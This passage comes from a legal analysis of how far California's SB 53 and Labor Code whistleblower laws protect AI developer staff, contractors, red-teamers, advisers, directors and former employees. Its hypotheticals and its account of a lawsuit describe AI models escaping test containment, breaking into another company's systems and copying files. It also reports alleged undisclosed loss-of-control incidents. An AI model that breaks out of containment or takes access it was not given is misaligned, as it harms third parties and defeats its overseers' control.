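The same letter cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety. That overstates the act, which protects people at publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud. The act might help an engineer who knows that her company is deceiving its shareholders about safety.

An employee can also sue over a firing that violates public policy, a claim that California's Supreme Court recognized in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980). Smith mentions it as an additional claim for someone fired for refusing to break the law. Courts require the policy to have a basis in law, such as a statute or regulation, so the claim is weakest where no rule addresses the danger. An engineer could argue that SB 53 itself expresses a public policy in favour of warnings about catastrophe. The company would reply that the Legislature considered whose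 warnings to protect and chose those of covered employees, and a court would probably find that persuasive.

A pending lawsuit could shrink the gap more than any of these. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. It does not list SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared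 to single the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

If the courts accept Bonta's theory, some dangerous conduct that doesn't violate SB 53 will turn out to violate other state statutes, and any employee will be able to report it under Section 1102.5. Even now, an engineer who sees her employer doing something similar could cite the complaint as a reason to believe that it is illegal. She would be risking her job on weak grounds, though, because the complaint contains allegations, not findings, and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. A judge might also doubt that every public nuisance counts as a violation of a statute.

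### One break-in, three versions

Suppose a training engineer at a large frontier developer learns that a model under test has entered another company's computer systems and copied some files. Nobody is hurt. She has no safety duties, so she is not a covered employee. The table compares her position with that of an evaluations researcher who is covered.

| Version | Does the law protect the training engineer? | Does it protect the evaluations researcher? |
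|---|---|---|
| (a) The company hid the break-in in a public statement | Yes | Yes |
| (b) The break-in may itself be a computer crime | Probably | Probably, and more securely if the danger is catastrophic |
| (c) The company broke no law or promise | No | Only if the danger is catastrophic |

In version (a), the company announces that its test environment has contained every model this year. If its framework lists containment among its measures against loss of control, the announcement is a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The engineer can report it to the attorney general, the Office of Emergency Services, her manager or a compliance officer who can investigate. The company might argue that one minor break-in has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but her belief would still be reasonable. The Unfair Competition Law, which is not limited to catastrophic risk, gives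 her a second ground for reporting.

Her position would be weaker if the company had said nothing. SB 53 does not require a developer to announce every escape, and silence alone is not a false statement. Partial disclosure falls between silence and a false statement. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. A figure like 27 is misleading if readers would take it for the full count.

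In version (b), the company makes no public statement, and the engineer reports the break-in to the police because she thinks it was a crime. A person who broke into the same systems on purpose would probably have committed one, since state and federal law prohibit unauthorized access to computers. But those crimes generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and no employee meant the model to break in. SB 53 refers to some conduct by models that would be a crime "if committed by a human", which suggests that the Legislature did not assume a model can commit one.

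The engineer doesn't have to settle that question, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law. A court should not expect her to resolve a point on which lawyers could disagree. It is unclear whether a judge would find her belief reasonable if she knew that the break-in was an accident and that the company stopped it at once. She would have much better grounds to suspect a crime if she knew that managers had seen signs that the agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources, and had let the tests continue. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" such signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

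The evaluations researcher would rely on the same general law to report a computer crime, because section 1107.1 covers only catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53's duties. If he reasonably believed that the model could soon carry out a catastrophic attack, he could report that danger to the attorney general without arguing that anyone had committed a crime. These sections would not protect either worker for warning the company that the model broke into, although that company may have the greatest need to know.

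In **version (c)**, the other company had agreed to let the model test its defences, so the entry was lawful. The developer follows its framework and describes the test accurately. But the model got in within minutes, and the engineer fears it could shut down a hospital network if it escaped. Section 1102.5 does not protect her if she tells the attorney general, because she has no violation to report.

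The evaluations researcher can report this danger only if he has reasonable grounds to believe that it meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A quick break-in alone is not enough. He would also need evidence of what the model could do next and how poorly the company contains it, which the training engineer may have. If the company opens its anonymous channel to all staff, she can report that evidence there, but she would depend on her anonymity and the company's goodwill, since neither section would protect her if the company identified her.

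## Contractors, outside testers, advisers and directors

The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis for a September 11 hearing that, under the amended bill, "third parties, such as red-teamers or auditors, are not protected".

That is true of most outsiders, but a company cannot make an employee a contractor just by calling her one. A tester employed by another firm also keeps her rights against that firm under Section 1102.5.

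### What outsiders do for AI developers

Red-teamers attack a model, for example by trying to get weapon instructions out of it. Evaluators measure what a model can do, and auditors check whether a company follows its own rules or the law. LawAI wrote that frontier companies frequently rely on contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and commonly hire them for longer engagements and in management roles. There seem to be no reliable figures on how many contractors they use. LawAI gave none, and no frontier developer appears to publish one. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but not how many outsiders worked on it.

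SB 53 nevertheless requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check that their safeguards work. Outsiders also find things that matter to the state, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

The table shows the likely position of five people who do such work in California.

| Worker | Report of a violation | Report of a danger |
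|---|---|---|
| Full-time freelancer with one client | Probably protected, as an employee | Probably protected if her job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Agency temp | Protected against the agency, and usually against the developer | Not protected against the agency; arguable against the developer |
| Employee of an evaluation firm | Protected against the firm, but probably not against the developer | Not protected against the firm; very doubtful against the developer |
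| Unpaid adviser | Not protected | Not protected |
| Board member | Not protected, unless also an employee | Not protected, unless also a covered employee |

### When a contractor is legally an employee

SB 53 does not define "employee", which Luskin counted among its faults. The definition has to come from elsewhere in the Labor Code, most obviously section 2775. According to the text on Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2775*, that section's test for employee status applies "for purposes of this code". Sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 are both part of the Labor Code, so the test should govern both.

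Under section 2775, anyone who provides labor or services for pay is an employee unless the hiring business proves three things:

- **A.** The worker is free from the business's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B.** The work is outside the usual course of the business.
- **C.** The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind as the work.

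Lawyers call this the ABC test. If the business fails to meet any one condition, the worker is an employee, whatever the contract calls her. The business bears the burden of proof, which helps a whistleblower, who would otherwise have to prove her status as well as the retaliation.

SB 53's exclusion of contractors is better read as leaving the test for who is a contractor unchanged, though a developer could object that the ABC test would bring back workers the Legislature deliberately removed. The developer could also invoke section 2775, under which a court that finds the ABC test unworkable in a particular context must use the test from *Borello*, a 1989 California Supreme Court decision. That test mainly considers whether the business has the right to control how the work is done, along with factors such as who supplies the tools and how long the relationship lasts. No court appears to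 have decided which test applies to SB 53, but a worker who takes daily instructions from a manager at the developer has a good case for being an employee under both.

The Labor Code also exempts many occupations from the ABC test. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5* list those to which *Borello* applies instead, and most, such as insurance agents and people who market music, have little to do with AI. Four exemptions could matter:

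- **Business-to-business contracts.** These must be between genuine businesses. Among other conditions, the provider must be free to take other clients, negotiate its own rates and set its own hours.
- **Professional services.** Guidance from UC San Diego lists fields such as marketing, graphic design and freelance writing. Testing models is not among them, though a developer might claim that someone who writes test prompts is a freelance writer.
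- **Licensed professionals.** Lawyers, accountants and engineers with an active state license are exempt. This could apply to an outside lawyer or an accountant who audits a developer, but few software engineers hold such a license.
- **Paid feedback.** This exemption is for people who give feedback on products to an organization that gathers it. They must be able to refuse requests without penalty and earn at least the minimum wage. It could fit some people who rate a model's answers online.

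An exempt worker is not automatically a contractor. She can still show that she is an employee under *Borello*.

**A full-time freelancer** has the best chance of protection of any outsider. Suppose a large frontier developer hires one as an "independent contractor" for 40 hours a week to test whether its models can carry out cyberattacks. She has no other clients, joins the team's meetings and takes her tasks from its manager.

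The developer would probably fail all three conditions. The manager directs her work, and she has no independent business. Condition B may be the hardest to meet, because SB 53 requires a large developer to assess whether its models have dangerous capabilities, and it would be strange to call that work outside the company's usual course of business. LawAI wrote only that it "could be possible to argue" that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts are employees, but the wording of section 2775 supports a firmer view.

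If she is an employee, she is also a covered employee, because her job is to assess the risk of critical safety incidents. She could then make a danger report with the same protection as a colleague on the payroll. But if the developer disputes her status, she may not get a ruling until after it has ended her contract and she has sued.

If she worked through her own company, served several AI developers and chose her own methods, the developer could argue that she meets the conditions of the business-to-business exemption, and she would have a much weaker case for employee status under *Borello*.

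### Agency workers and client employers

A staffing agency usually employs a temp, but someone else directs the temp's work. Section 1102.5(i), reproduced on Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), accounts for this by including in "employer" a "client employer" as section 2810.3 of the Labor Code defines it. A client employer is a business that obtains workers from a labor contractor to do work within its usual course of business.

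That definition leaves out a business with fewer than 25 workers in total, and one with five or fewer agency workers at any given time. The work must also take place on the client's premises or worksite, so a temp who tests models from home is in a weaker position. Section 2810.3's definition of "worker" excludes managers and professionals who are exempt from overtime pay, so an agency's hourly data labeler fits more easily than a highly paid machine learning engineer from the same agency.

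Subdivision (i) also covers the employers listed in section 6400(b), a workplace safety rule for sites that several employers share. The list includes the employer responsible for safety conditions at the site, which in a developer's own offices is usually the developer. This gives the engineer another argument, but it is unclear whether a court would accept it when her report had nothing to do with a hazard at the site.

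SB 53 has no equivalent of subdivision (i). Section 1107.1 binds only a "frontier developer", and a staffing agency is not one because it has not trained a frontier model.

An agency temp therefore has different rights depending on what she reports. Suppose an agency places her in a large developer's office to test whether a model will help with chemical weapons. She learns that the company's transparency report describes tests that nobody ran, and she tells the attorney general. Section 1102.5 bars the agency from dropping her for this. It also bars the developer from ending her placement for it, if the developer counts as her client employer.

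Suppose instead the company has described its tests accurately, but she believes the model could help someone kill hundreds of people. If she sends that warning to the attorney general, her agency can stop finding her work without breaking either section, because she has no violation to report and section 1107.1 does not bind the agency.

If the developer ends her placement, she may still have a claim against it on one of two grounds. The first is that the developer and the agency jointly employ her. California law allows a worker to have two employers at once, and a company that sets her hours and supervises her tasks could plausibly be the second. She probably could not rely on the ABC test to prove this, because a state appeal court declined to apply it to joint employment in *Curry v. Equilon Enterprises* (2018).

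The second ground is the wording of SB 53. Section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against "a covered employee", not "its" covered employee. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain responsibilities, without specifying whose. The temp is the agency's employee and her work is to assess the risk of an incident, so section 1107.1, read literally, protects her from retaliation by the developer.

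The developer would reply that when the Legislature wants to make a client liable for another company's workers, it says so expressly, as in section 1102.5(i). That reply is strong, so joint employment looks like the better argument. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that represents employers, pointed to California's broad definitions of "employee" and its joint-employer rules, and suggested that AI developers check that their contractors and service providers also comply.

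A company may promise agency staff more protection in its own policy than the law gives them, as OpenAI does, but they may be unable to enforce that promise in court.

### Staff of outside evaluation firms

An evaluation firm tests models for developers but has its own staff and management, so its employee could face retaliation from both the firm and the developer. The firm could dismiss her, and the developer could sue her, cut off her access to its systems or press the firm to take her off the work.

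Section 1102.5 gives an employee of an outside firm the same protection against that firm as any other California employee has against their employer. The section covers information that discloses "a violation" of law and does not require that the employer committed it. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a state appeal court accepted that the section covers reports about third parties. So if she reports that the developer has broken SB 53, the firm may not punish her for it.

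An outside tester may be the first person to notice some violations. Suppose her firm had two days with a model and tested one narrow skill, and she then read in the developer's transparency report that independent experts had assessed the model for all catastrophic risks. She knows how little her firm did, so she may have grounds to report a misleading statement.

Section 1102.5 protects her if she reports to a government agency or her own manager, but it may not if she reports to the developer's compliance officer. It covers internal reports only when they go to someone with authority over the worker or to a fellow employee, and the compliance officer is neither. The section's trade secret exception is also a bigger problem for her than for many workers, because much of what she handles belongs to the developer and her firm has probably promised to keep it secret.

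Section 1102.5 does not protect her against the firm if she reports a danger that breaks no law. Section 1107.1 doesn't either, because her firm is not a frontier developer. This leaves out people with unusually good evidence, such as a professional evaluator who finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. SB 53 protects a report of that kind when a covered employee makes it.

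She has very little recourse against the developer. It is not her employer, and an independent evaluation done in her firm's own offices does not make it a client employer. She could argue, as the temp could, that she is literally "a covered employee" of somebody. A court would probably reject that argument, because the committee's statement names red-teamers and auditors as people the amendment left out. Accepting it would also have odd results, such as requiring the developer to notify another company's staff of their rights under SB 53.

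If a court did accept it, the main effect would be that a developer could not use a confidentiality agreement with an evaluation firm to stop the firm's staff from making protected reports to the attorney general.

SB 53 does not protect the testing firm itself. A developer that dislikes a report to the state can cancel the firm's contract or withdraw access to its models. LawAI noted that evaluation providers have no protection even for taking part in a government investigation. A firm that depends on a few developers for its income therefore has a reason to discourage its staff from reporting to the state, though Section 1102.5 bars it from adopting a rule against reporting violations to the government.

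### AB 1405 and the staff of AI auditors

AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, became law on September 9, 2026. It does not change SB 53's whistleblower sections but adds a narrow protection for auditors' employees. According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not stop an employee from telling the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that the auditor is violating AB 1405, or from using the registry's form for reporting misconduct. The auditor also may not retaliate against an employee who does so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is out of compliance.

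The rule binds only the auditor and covers only the auditor's own breaches. For example, an employee could report her firm for assigning someone to an audit six months after that person was responsible for the same work at the developer, because AB 1405 requires a 12-month gap. She could not use the rule to report that the developer's model is dangerous or that the developer has broken SB 53.

Auditors' duties under AB 1405 may indirectly help an employee of an audit firm. An audit report must include the results, the limits of the audit, and whether the developer followed its internal safety protocols, where these are within the audit's scope. If a manager deletes a finding that the developer skipped a required test, the firm may have broken the law, and the employee can report that.

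AB 1405 adds little to an employee's existing rights, because Section 1102.5 already protects her when she tells the state about her employer's violations. The clearest gain is that the new rule has no trade secret exception.

The rule will also take time to matter, because auditors don't have to register until January 1, 2029, the state's deadline for opening the registry. From then on, they must register before they offer or conduct a covered audit, which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably qualify, but a test of whether a model can write malware might not, so some evaluation firms may never have to register.

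Few developers are legally required to hire an auditor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a companion bill, found in July that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. SB 813, covered alongside AB 1405 in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), did not change that. The California Senate described the bill's framework for independent verification organizations as voluntary.

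If the state makes outside testing compulsory, as Newsom proposed in November, more evaluators will see dangerous results, and the gap in their protection will matter more. Anthropic published one model for such a system in June, which the committee's analysis of SB 813 summarized. Under that model, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and would have to keep confidential information secret, but would otherwise be largely free to publish their concerns, including about the developer's conduct. That would make it harder for a developer to silence an evaluation firm, but it would not stop the firm from dismissing an employee who disagreed with what it chose to publish.

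### Advisers and board members

**Unpaid advisers** are outside both sections. Suppose a professor of virology joins a developer's biosecurity panel without pay and sees test results that alarm her. The ABC test applies only to people who work "for remuneration", so it does not make her an employee, and LawAI reads neither SB 53 nor the rest of the Labor Code as protecting volunteers. If she warned the attorney general and the developer removed her from the panel or sued her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, she could not rely on either section.

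Payment could change this, because a developer that gave her a fee or shares would have to prove all three conditions of the ABC test. It could probably show that nobody controls how she forms her opinions, but it might struggle to show that advice on biological risk is outside its usual business, or that a professor on a university salary runs an independent consultancy. A court might still be reluctant to treat someone who attends four meetings a year as an employee, so the result is hard to predict.

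Her university is her employer, so Section 1102.5 prohibits it from punishing her for reporting that the developer broke the law. The university might want to punish her if, for instance, the developer funds her laboratory. The section would not protect her if she had reported only a danger.

**Board members** are in a similar position, though they may know much more. A director of a large developer could read several warnings about the same model, and management's response to each, in the quarterly reports from the company's anonymous channel, even if no single employee has seen them all.

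LawAI gave board members as an example of people whom other whistleblower laws cover but California's does not. A director who is also an executive has an employee's rights through that job, and could be a covered employee if the job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside director is not an employee, so if she believes the company is ignoring a catastrophic danger and tells the attorney general, SB 53 does not prevent the company from removing her.

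A director might argue that her fee makes her an employee under the ABC test. The argument is untested and looks weak, because directors oversee the company's managers instead of working under them. The Legislature can also include directors when it wants to, as it did in section 3351 of the Labor Code, which counts paid directors as employees for workers' compensation.

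## Former employees, departing staff and staff outside California

An outside director lacks SB 53's protection because she was never an employee. It is unclear whether the law protects a researcher who has left the company. Section 1107.1, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, refers throughout to "a covered employee" but does not mention former employees or specify whether that status continues after the job ends.

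### Punishment after leaving for an earlier report

A company that fires a covered employee for reporting a danger is clearly retaliating against an employee, because she still has her job when it acts. The case is harder when a researcher reports a danger in March, resigns in April and learns in June that the company has cancelled her shares, sued her over documents she sent to the attorney general, or warned another lab not to hire her.

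The company would argue that she was not a covered employee because by June she was not "responsible for" any risk. She has the better argument, because section 1107.1 lets "a covered employee" ask a court for temporary relief, and the people who most need that relief are those the company has already dismissed. The term must therefore include some former employees.

The US Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997). It held that the federal ban on retaliation in discrimination cases protected a man whose former employer had allegedly given him a bad reference. That decision does not bind a California court interpreting a California statute, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether the False Claims Act protects former employees.

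Section 1102.5 raises the same question. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice to staff at a California state university, gives the section's definition of an employee as "any person employed by an employer", which could include former employees or only current ones. In *Brown v. City of Inglewood* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the definition excludes elected officials, even paid ones, according to Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*. The case did not concern people who had left a job, but a developer would still cite it to argue against stretching the definition. The researcher would answer that she was an ordinary employee when she reported.

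If a court rejected both claims, she would have narrower options. Section 1050 of the Labor Code prohibits an employer from using a misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting work, but it would not help her if the company had told the other lab the truth about her report. If the company sued her, she could invoke California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a judge dismiss a suit over statements to public bodies early unless the company shows it has a real chance of winning.

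### Reports made after leaving

Suppose instead that the researcher reported nothing while she worked there. Three months after leaving, she reads the transparency report for a model she tested and sees that it misstates her worst result. If she tells the attorney general, section 1107.1 probably does not protect her. By then she is no longer responsible for any risk, and the list of recipients, which includes "a person with authority over the covered employee", seems written for current employees. Section 1102.5 has much the same problem.

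A company can no longer fire a former employee, but it can sue her for breach of confidentiality, and the prospect of legal bills may be enough to keep her quiet. Two other laws give her some help. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline takes calls from anyone with information about a possible violation, and the office must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an April 2025 hearing on SB 53. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives individuals immunity from trade secret claims when they confidentially tell a government official about a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention claims for breach of contract.

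Neither law offers much help to a former employee who wants to report a danger that involves no legal violation. Section 1107.1 allows such reports to the hotline, but only from covered employees.

### A new employer and an old report

AI companies often hire from one another, so a whistleblower's next employer may be a competitor with similar secrets. Section 1102.5(d), as Justia reproduces it, prohibits an employer from retaliating against an employee for using her rights under the section "in any former employment". If she reported one lab's false safety claim and then moved to another, the second lab could not fire her for that report. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code extends similar protection to job applicants, so the second lab could not refuse to hire her for it either.

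Both rules protect reports of violations, but section 1107.1 has no equivalent for reports of danger. It protects a covered employee who reports that "the frontier developer's activities" are dangerous, which most naturally means the activities of the developer that is retaliating. A biologist who warned the state about one company's model could therefore lose her job at the next company for that warning, even though the first company could not lawfully have dismissed her for it.

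### The ban on contracts that prevent disclosure

Before SB 53, California's whistleblower law did not expressly mention contracts; Section 1102.5(a) bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting violations. The bill's sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies' confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticize the company) often restricted nearly every disclosure that the law did not explicitly protect. The draft before the committee prohibited only rules, regulations and policies. By the time of a later committee analysis, the ban included contracts and protected any employee. The enacted version kept contracts in the ban but protected only covered employees.

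Section 1107.1 contains two such bans:

- **Subdivision (a)** prohibits a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a danger report, or a report that the developer has violated SB 53, to one of the permitted recipients.
- **Subdivision (b)** prohibits a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making any disclosure that Section 1102.5 protects. This adds violations of other laws, such as fraud, and other recipients, such as the police.

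Only subdivision (a) includes the word "enforce", which matters for older agreements. If a safety researcher and her company signed a broad confidentiality agreement in 2024, the company did not break SB 53 by signing it, but it would now break subdivision (a) by using it to stop her from warning the attorney general.

Unlike subdivision (a), subdivision (b) probably includes Section 1102.5's trade secret exception, because (b) protects only disclosures that the general law already protects. Neither subdivision prevents a company from forbidding staff to speak to journalists or the public.

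### Agreements signed on the last day

Companies often offer severance pay in return for an agreement that restricts what a departing employee can say. SB 53 does not mention these agreements, but subdivision (a) should apply to one that a covered employee signs on her last day, because she is still covered when the developer enters into it.

If an employee signs an exit agreement before she leaves, the developer could object that it restricts her speech only after she has left, when she is no longer covered. That reading would make the ban nearly useless against exit agreements, which mainly control what people say afterwards. The instruction to construe the act liberally also counts against it. Her position is weaker if she signs a week after leaving, because she must then persuade the court that a former employee can be a covered employee.

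Even if the ban applies, a company can satisfy it by adding a sentence that allows protected reports, and still keep a clause that bars workers from criticizing it publicly. Smith writes in a guide to severance agreements that they cannot waive an employee's right to report crimes, but that courts often uphold limits on what employees say after leaving. The rule about crimes helps little here, because SB 53 punishes violations with civil penalties.

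A departing employee's right to report is also separate from her right to sue. Severance agreements usually require her to give up legal claims against the company. SB 53 prohibits contracts that prevent disclosure, but it does not prohibit settling a retaliation claim. A researcher who accepts severance pay may therefore lose the right to sue over her dismissal but still be able to warn the state.

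### Secrecy agreements with staff who were never covered

Luskin observed that SB 53's ban protects only covered employees, so a pretraining engineer must rely on other laws. She can argue that a confidentiality agreement is a "policy" under Section 1102.5(a). This argument seems persuasive for a standard form the company gives to everyone, but less so for terms she negotiated.

Section 12964.5 of the Government Code, which the Silenced No More Act of 2021 strengthened, gives a departing employee more protection. It prohibits employers from including in a separation agreement any term that stops a worker from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The section does not limit whom she can tell, so an engineer who believes her company lied about its safety tests could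 argue that her exit agreement cannot stop her from telling a newspaper. The company might reply that a false public statement is not an act "in the workplace".

The section does not help an employee report a danger that breaks no law, because it lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. If the pretraining engineer leaves with evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the company has broken no law, an exit agreement can probably stop her from telling even the attorney general.

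### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. William Saunders, a former safety researcher, described the terms to a Senate subcommittee that September. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he testified that the agreement also prohibited people from telling anyone they had signed it.

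Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit documents and released former staff from the clause unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

SB 53 would now prohibit a frontier developer from offering a covered employee the old terms without an exception for protected reports. Saunders would probably have qualified as a covered employee, because he worked on a team that studied how to control highly capable models. The secrecy clause would need an exception too. An unlawful agreement itself violates the Labor Code, and subdivision (b) protects a covered employee's right to report it.

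The position on equity is less clear. The Public Press wrote that SB 53 protects salary and benefits but does not mention equity clawbacks, though section 1107.1 does not mention salary or benefits either. The section prohibits retaliation without listing its forms, so cancelling a covered employee's shares because she made a protected report should count as retaliation. If the company cancels them because she refuses to sign a contract, she may have made no report for it to retaliate against. Her best argument would be that the company was using her shares to force her into an illegal contract, but that argument fails if the contract allows protected reports. Other law would then determine whether the company could take the shares.

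### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Saunders and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking AI companies to accept four principles. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because those protections focused on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

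| What the letter asked for | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested benefits for such criticism | A ban on contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but no right to criticize publicly |
| An anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous internal channel for covered employees of large developers, with reports shared with directors |
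| Freedom for current and former staff to raise risks publicly while protecting trade secrets | No equivalent |
| No retaliation against current or former staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes fail | No equivalent |

SB 53 addresses the letter's complaint about dangers that break no law, but only for covered employees. Most of the named signers had already left the companies they were writing about, and the letter was written to the public, so section 1107.1 would probably not have protected the people who signed it.

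### Staff who work outside California

SB 53 has no express rule on whether it protects people who work outside California. It requires developers to notify covered employees who work remotely, but this does not establish that the law protects workers in other states, because remote employees may live in California.

California courts generally presume that state statutes apply only within the state. Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?* (2026) explains that courts decide the reach of each employment statute separately, from its text, purpose and history. The reach of the wage statement law depends mainly on where the employee works. In a harassment case, an appeal court considered where the conduct happened and whether anyone at the California headquarters took part in it or approved it.

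In *Saberin v. Alation* (July 2026), a state appeal court held that two laws restricting employers' use of arrest records did not protect a man who worked remotely from Utah. Alation, a software company headquartered in California, had fired him after his arrest in Florida. Both executives who decided to fire him were in Illinois at the time, and a human resources employee in California had given only minor input.

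A whistleblower could use the same reasoning to her advantage. If executives in San Francisco fire an evaluations researcher in Seattle for warning the attorney general, the unlawful decision is made in California. She could add that SB 53 exists to bring dangers to the state's attention, which doesn't depend on where she works. The argument is reasonable but uncertain, because the Legislature could have mentioned workers in other states and did not.

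Rulings on Section 1102.5 itself are less encouraging, at least for staff abroad. In *Daramola v. Oracle America* (2024), the plaintiff worked from Montreal for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary and reported a suspected fraud to Oracle America, its US sister company, and to the federal securities regulator. The trial court dismissed his state claim because of where he worked, according to FindLaw's *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the dismissal. Its opinion deals mainly with two federal laws, but Oncidi (2024), a lawyer at Proskauer, reads it as also covering Section 1102.5.

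A Los Angeles judge reached a similar result in rulings.law's *Tentative Ruling* (2025), involving an executive who had moved to Greece for a Los Angeles company. The judge rejected his whistleblower claim based on cases about wages and overtime, and did not consider where the company had decided to dismiss him. The ruling does not bind other courts, and *Saberin* gives a whistleblower grounds to argue that the place of the decision matters. Even so, a researcher employed in London by a British subsidiary under a British contract would have a poor chance of relying on either section.

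A contract clause that applies California law does not by itself extend the state's statutes to workers elsewhere. The executive in Greece had such a clause, and the *Saberin* court held that it brings in the presumption against applying California statutes outside the state, unless it says otherwise. A developer could therefore promise its staff in other states the protections of section 1107.1, and breaking that promise might support a claim for breach of contract. In *Paparella v. Plume Design* (2022), a federal judge dismissed an Arizona worker's California statutory claims, with permission to amend them, but let his contract claim proceed.

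People who work in California for a company based elsewhere are in a much stronger position, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer without regard to where its headquarters are. Section 925 of the Labor Code also prevents employers from forcing staff who live and work in California to litigate elsewhere or give up the protection of California law. A state appeal court applied the section in *LGCY Power v. Super. Ct* (Midpage). It covers terms an employer imposes as a condition of employment, so an engineer could use it more easily against a clause in her original contract than against one in a severance agreement she was free to refuse.

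## How SB 1047 and the drafts of SB 53 defined the protected worker

The limits that exclude a pretraining engineer, a freelance red-teamer and an unpaid biosecurity adviser from section 1107.1's protection were late additions to SB 53. SB 1047 protected every employee of a developer, and so did SB 53 from February 2025 until at least July. In SB 1047 and those versions of SB 53, the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing" determined which non-employees were also protected. By September 5, the Legislature had applied the phrase to employees in SB 53 and removed protection for non-employees.

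The table shows which workers each text protected under its own whistleblower rules, leaving aside Section 1102.5. A "risk role" means involvement in assessing, managing or addressing the risk named in the text.

| Worker | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, February and March 2025 | SB 53, July 8, 2025 | SB 53, September 5, 2025, and as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
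| Other employees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual freelancers | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unclear | Only if legally employees with a risk role |
| Staff of contractor firms | Yes | Arguable | Partly, if the firm did risk work | Very doubtful |
| Unpaid advisers | With a risk role | With a risk role | Unclear | No |
| Officers | Yes | Yes | If employees | Only if employees with a risk role |
| Outside directors | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |

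### SB 1047's definition of an employee

Section 22607 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) protected an "employee" and gave the word an enlarged meaning. It adopted the definition in section 1132.4 of the Labor Code, then added two groups:

- contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" from the models the bill covered;
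- corporate officers.

Section 1132.4, part of a chapter on professional strikebreakers, defines an employee as a person who works for wages or a salary under a contract of employment. The February 2025 draft of SB 53 seems to reproduce this definition. The definition does not depend on job duties, so a recruiter or a data centre technician qualified just as a safety researcher did.

SB 1047's broad definition of an employee mattered because the bill also protected reports of danger. It would have protected an employee who told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage), even if her employer had broken no law. A pretraining engineer has no protection for such a warning today but would have had it under SB 1047.

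Most officers are employees, so naming them in the definition mainly prevented disputes about their status. The definition did not mention directors. An unpaid director who helped assess a model's risks might have claimed protection as an unpaid adviser, but a director who received a fee and only supervised management had no obvious basis for claiming it.

### Did SB 1047 cover virtually everyone?

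The definition covered nearly everyone on a developer's payroll. For people who worked for a developer in other ways, it was narrower and less clear than it first appears.

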